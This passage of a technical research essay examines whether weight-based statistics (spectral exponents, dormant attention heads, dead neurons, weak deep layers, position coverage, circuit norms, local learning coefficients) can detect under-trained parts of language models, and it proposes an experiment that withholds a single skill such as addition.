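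Thamm and colleagues doubted that the tails follow power laws. Statistical tests rejected a power law for three of the four matrices they examined most closely and for six of eight others. They therefore treat α as a rough description of a spectrum. It can still be estimated for any matrix, including one whose tail does not follow a power law.

Wilson and colleagues, whose team includes Mahoney, have since tried to give the approach a firmer basis in statistics. They derived a measure of quality called the free energy, which uses only the final layer's weight matrix W. It contains an adjustable constant, and at the constant's best value the free energy is

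F = ½(1 + log 2π) + ½ log(A/G)

where A is the arithmetic mean of the squared singular values and G is their geometric mean. Lower values should indicate better models. The free energy correlated well with test accuracy among image classifiers and within two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen3.5.

However, this formula cannot detect missing training. F is lowest when all the singular values are equal, and a random matrix with far more rows than columns comes close to that. An untrained final layer could therefore get an excellent score. The derivation assumes that the weights already fit the training data, so the formula applies to comparisons between trained models.

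### Resetting trained layers

Researchers can create parts that are certainly untrained by resetting a trained model's matrices to their starting values. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, did this with Pythia-1B, whose starting weights are public. They reset one matrix at a time and measured how often the model still correctly predicted the next token of Wikipedia text. The table averages the results over the layers.

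| Matrix reset | Average α | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 47.7% |
| Attention queries, keys and values | 29.2 | 42.2% |
| Attention output | 21.9 | 42.7% |
| Feed-forward, first matrix | 25.3 | 33.3% |
| Feed-forward, second matrix | 28.1 | 41.1% |

Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that α is unrelated to performance or training. They make a good case on performance. Many resets reduced the model's accuracy only slightly, though resetting the first feed-forward matrix reduced it by 14 points, and α did not reliably indicate which resets reduced it most. In GPT-2, the correlation between a randomised layer's α and the model's accuracy was only −0.04.

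As a test of training history, though, α did well in Pythia. None of the reset matrices, which had lost all their training, had an exponent in the supposedly healthy range of 2 to 6, including those whose training the model could manage without.

That success depends partly on size, because a small untrained layer can look well trained by chance. Mason-Williams and colleagues also generated 10,000 random 512 × 512 matrices, and 17% of them had exponents between 2 and 6. For 768 × 768 matrices, the share was 8%.

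A layer can have a high exponent even after it has learned. In another experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues fixed the singular values of small networks so that the exponent α stayed near a chosen level, and trained only the singular vectors. Networks with exponents of 18 to 20 learned to recognise handwritten digits with 90% accuracy, about as well as networks fixed between 2 and 6. Developers do not train models this way, but the experiment shows that learning does not require a heavy tail. The final exponent also depends on the starting weights, because networks that began with higher exponents tended to end with higher ones.

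The other common spectral measures have a more basic weakness. They depend on the scale of the weights, so rescaling can give them almost any value without changing what the network computes. Suppose a network multiplies its input by W₁, sets negative results to zero, and then multiplies by W₂. Doubling W₁ and halving W₂ leaves the outputs unchanged, but it quadruples λ_max in the first layer and divides it by four in the second. The exponent α stays the same because it depends only on ratios between eigenvalues.

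None of these experiments tests a matrix that received some training but not enough. A matrix reset to its initial values is like a token that never occurs in the training data. Resetting matrices to a series of early checkpoints instead would show how quickly α responds to training.

### Attention heads that contribute little

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it must attend to at least one position. Heads with nothing useful to copy often put most of their attention on an "attention sink", usually the first token. The sink's value vector is close to zero, so the head's output is too.

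Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, turned this into a norm test. They average the length of a head's output over all positions in a text and divide it by the average for all heads in the same layer:

score of head i = ‖outputᵢ‖ / (average of ‖outputⱼ‖ over the heads j in the layer)

A head counts as dormant if its score is below a threshold. The researchers set the outputs of dormant heads to zero in six models and tested the models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. They could zero out 15% to 26% of the heads, depending on the model, before average accuracy fell by one percentage point. In a larger version of the study with 14 models, using the best of several scores for each model, the average share of heads they could zero out was 21% on a test of physical common sense and 14% on a test of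 what pronouns refer to.

The dormant heads differ from one text to the next, so these figures do not mean that developers could delete a fifth of the heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, 46 of the 1,024 heads were dormant on 95% of the questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but no head was dormant on all of them. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2 that is dormant on Wikipedia articles but active on code from GitHub, so a test on Wikipedia alone would have made it look useless.

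Checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B give the clearest evidence that dormancy does not indicate a lack of training. Before the model had seen 5 billion tokens, fewer than 0.1% of its heads were dormant. The share had risen sharply by about 55 billion tokens, then mostly declined, reaching 16.5% at the end of this stage of training. Short head outputs are therefore almost absent when the model is least trained, the opposite of what we would expect if they were a sign of under-training. Individual heads also changed; one in layer 15, for example, became dormant early and was active again by about 2 trillion tokens.

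Differences between types of text support the same conclusion. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that dormant heads in Llama-3.1-8B were most common on ordinary English prose and least common on text with code, mathematics, citations and links. This contradicts their suggestion that familiar prose might activate more heads. A simpler explanation is that many heads specialise in structured text and are dormant on ordinary prose. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes attention sinks as a learned strategy, and cites evidence that the heads relying on them most are in highly redundant parts of the network.

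### Neurons that never activate

Some neurons can lose their gradient completely, like the dead features of a sparse autoencoder. Many older models use the activation function max(0, z), which is zero whenever the neuron's weighted sum z is negative. A neuron that outputs zero on every training text gets no gradient, so it never learns.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for dead neurons in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of varied text and called a neuron dead if it was never active. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons were dead. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

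Voita and colleagues do not establish whether these neurons can never activate or respond only to very rare patterns. Their sample is small compared with OPT's 180 billion training tokens. A pattern that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear about 1,800 times in training but have about an 80% chance of being absent from the sample. Many of the active neurons in the same layers respond to only a few tokens, such as the variants of "weather", so some neurons that appear dead could detect rarer words.

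The length of a neuron's incoming weight vector could help decide between these explanations. If weight decay applies to these weights, the vector of a neuron that was off throughout training should have shrunk towards zero, like an untied input embedding of an absent token. A detector for a rare pattern should have a longer vector, because training examples with the pattern kept updating it. A neuron that was active early and then died would be harder to classify. The test is also less useful for many newer models, whose smoother activation functions rarely output exactly zero.

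Even truly dead neurons may be spare capacity rather than a sign of a gap in the data. The OPT model with 350 million parameters has no dead neurons, and Voita and colleagues attribute this to the model normalising the hidden state after each attention and feed-forward block instead of before.

### Weak deep layers

Whole layers can also contribute very little. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2025) argues that nearly half the layers in modern language models are less effective than expected, mostly the deep ones. It attributes this to Pre-Norm, the common practice of normalising the hidden state before each block. Each block then receives an input of standard size but adds its output to a hidden state that keeps growing. If every layer added an unrelated vector of length 1, the hidden state would have length 8 after 64 layers, and the next layer could change it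 only slightly. A layer that changes almost nothing also has little influence on the loss, so it learns slowly.

This is the best case for calling a layer under-trained, because the explanation suggests a remedy that researchers can test by retraining. The remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the normalised input of layer l by √l, which slows the growth of the hidden state. Models of 130 million to 7 billion parameters trained with it performed better than standard ones, and *The Curse of Depth* attributes the gain to the deeper layers contributing more.

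Later work questions that explanation. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) measured where computation happens in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. With LayerNorm Scaling, computation moved to earlier layers, and changes to later layers had smaller effects. The method may thus improve models without making their deep layers more useful. Deep layers did contribute more in models that started with few layers and gained others during training, so a layer's contribution depends on more than how many steps it has trained.

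Depth itself plays a part. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained models with 12 to 32 layers and kept everything else the same. In the deeper models, each layer had less effect on later ones, and swapping two layers made less difference. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tested models with up to 512 layers. Pre-Norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and were worse at 512. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, even with the best learning rate chosen for each depth.

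Weak layers may also be redundant. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the depth-dependent part of the loss falls in proportion to 1/depth. The paper says this is probably because many layers do similar work and average out each other's errors. If so, removing a fully trained layer does little harm, and training it for longer would not make it much more important. The retraining results show that design affects how much deep layers do, but not that weak layers in existing models lack training.

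### Positions that training rarely covers

Positions are an intermediate case, because they usually have no stored vectors in current models, but researchers can count how often training covers them. In a text of L tokens, L − k pairs of tokens are exactly k positions apart. The share of pairs separated by more than a fraction f of the text is about

(1 − f)²

Only 25% of pairs are more than half the text apart, and 6% are more than three-quarters apart. Long distances are even rarer because many documents are much shorter than the longest text a model accepts.

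In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024), An and colleagues argue that this imbalance is why many models handle only part of their advertised text length well. They tested this by changing the position numbers when the model runs, so that distant tokens appear at distances the model met more often in training. This raised the scores of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B by more than 10 points on long-text benchmarks without further training. The experiment resembles GlitchPatch, which replaces a glitch token with familiar ones. In both cases the model already had the ability it needed, but failed because the input was presented in a way it had rarely seen in training.

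A related gap arises inside the attention heads. Most current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of entries in the query and key vectors by an angle proportional to the position, with a different speed for each pair. In a common setting with 64 pairs, the slowest needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn. During training on texts of 4,096 tokens, that pair rotates by at most 27 degrees, and 18 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn. *LongRoPE2* (2025) suggests that insufficient training of the slow pairs contributes to failures on longer texts. Its method adjusts the rotation speeds and then trains the model further.

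Some position-related neurons also take a long time to form. Voita and colleagues trained a model with 125 million parameters and looked for neurons that switch on and off at regular position intervals. They found them after 300,000 batches, but not after 50,000 or 150,000. The absence of these neurons could therefore indicate short training in a small model, but not in the largest OPT models, which lack them even after full training.

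### A norm or neighbour test for circuits

Measuring a circuit is harder than measuring a head, because what matters is how its parts connect. The lengths of the separate matrices are a poor guide. A head's attention depends on the product of its query and key matrices, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. A norm test for circuits should therefore measure products. Suppose matrix A writes the output of an early head into the hidden state, and B reads the input of a later head. One candidate is

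‖BA‖ / (‖B‖ ‖A‖), where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries

For unrelated random matrices, this ratio is about 1/√d, where d is the length of the hidden state, or 0.016 for d = 4,096. A much higher value suggests that the later head uses the earlier head's output. But a value near 0.016 does not show that a circuit is missing, since there is no reason to expect most pairs of heads to be connected. As with concepts absent from training, the weights do not show where the missing circuit should have been.

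A neighbour test has similar problems. Two heads can do the same job with very different weights, because rotating the query and key vectors together leaves their dot products unchanged. Researchers would therefore have to compare products of the weight matrices, or the heads' behaviour on the same texts. They would also need a reference group, like the unused tokens in Land and Bartolo's method. Matrices reset to their starting values could provide one, but the heads of a model that lacks only one skill should not resemble them, because other text has trained those heads.

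### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures the shape of the loss surface around the trained weights instead of the weights themselves. Small changes to the weights that raise the loss by less than ε form a region whose volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^κ as ε shrinks, and κ is the coefficient. If the loss rises with the square of a weight's change, that weight contributes ½. If it rises with the fourth power, the weight contributes ¼, and a weight with no effect contributes nothing. A high coefficient means that many weights need precise values.

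Researchers estimate κ by making many small random changes to the weights, keeping them near the trained values, and measuring the average rise in the loss:

κ ≈ (n / log n) × (average loss after the changes − original loss), where n is the number of training examples

Researchers can change only the weights of one head, or measure the loss only on one kind of text. Unlike the size of a matrix, the exact coefficient does not depend on how a network divides its scale between layers, but it requires data and far more computation than a spectrum does. Wilson and colleagues mention it among the measures that seem to correlate with model quality.

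A low coefficient would not distinguish under-trained heads from idle or redundant ones, which also have many weights that can change without much effect. A negative estimate means that random changes to the weights often lower the loss, so the weights are not at a minimum and training could still improve them. But large language models rarely finish training at an exact minimum, so negative values could appear in many heads.

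### Withholding one skill

Researchers could compare all these statistics on models with a known gap in their training. They could train two small models from the same starting weights on the same text in the same order, but replace every written-out addition in one model's data with other text of the same length. Digits and plus signs would still appear elsewhere, so unusual token embeddings could not reveal the gap. They could also train models on 100, 10,000 or a million additions to measure how each statistic changes with exposure. As controls, other pairs should differ only in some irrelevant text, because any change to the data alters the weights a little.

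The researchers would then compute each model's singular values, α, head output norms, dead neurons, connection strengths and local learning coefficients. A useful statistic should distinguish the models that never saw addition from the rest across several random starts. It should also work without a matching model for comparison, since nobody has a second copy of a commercial model trained on the missing text.

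The layer-wide statistics would probably not show that a model was barely trained on addition. Other text would still train every matrix, and heads that might have learned addition would probably learn something else. The local learning coefficient is more likely to reveal the gap if researchers measure it on addition problems, but they would already have to suspect the gap, and asking the model to add would take less work.

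Finally, the researchers could restore the missing text and continue training to see which heads and neurons change as the model learns to add. If those parts had not looked unusual in the earlier statistics, the researchers could not have used the statistics to locate the gap, even if some of the statistics had correctly distinguished the models that lacked the skill.
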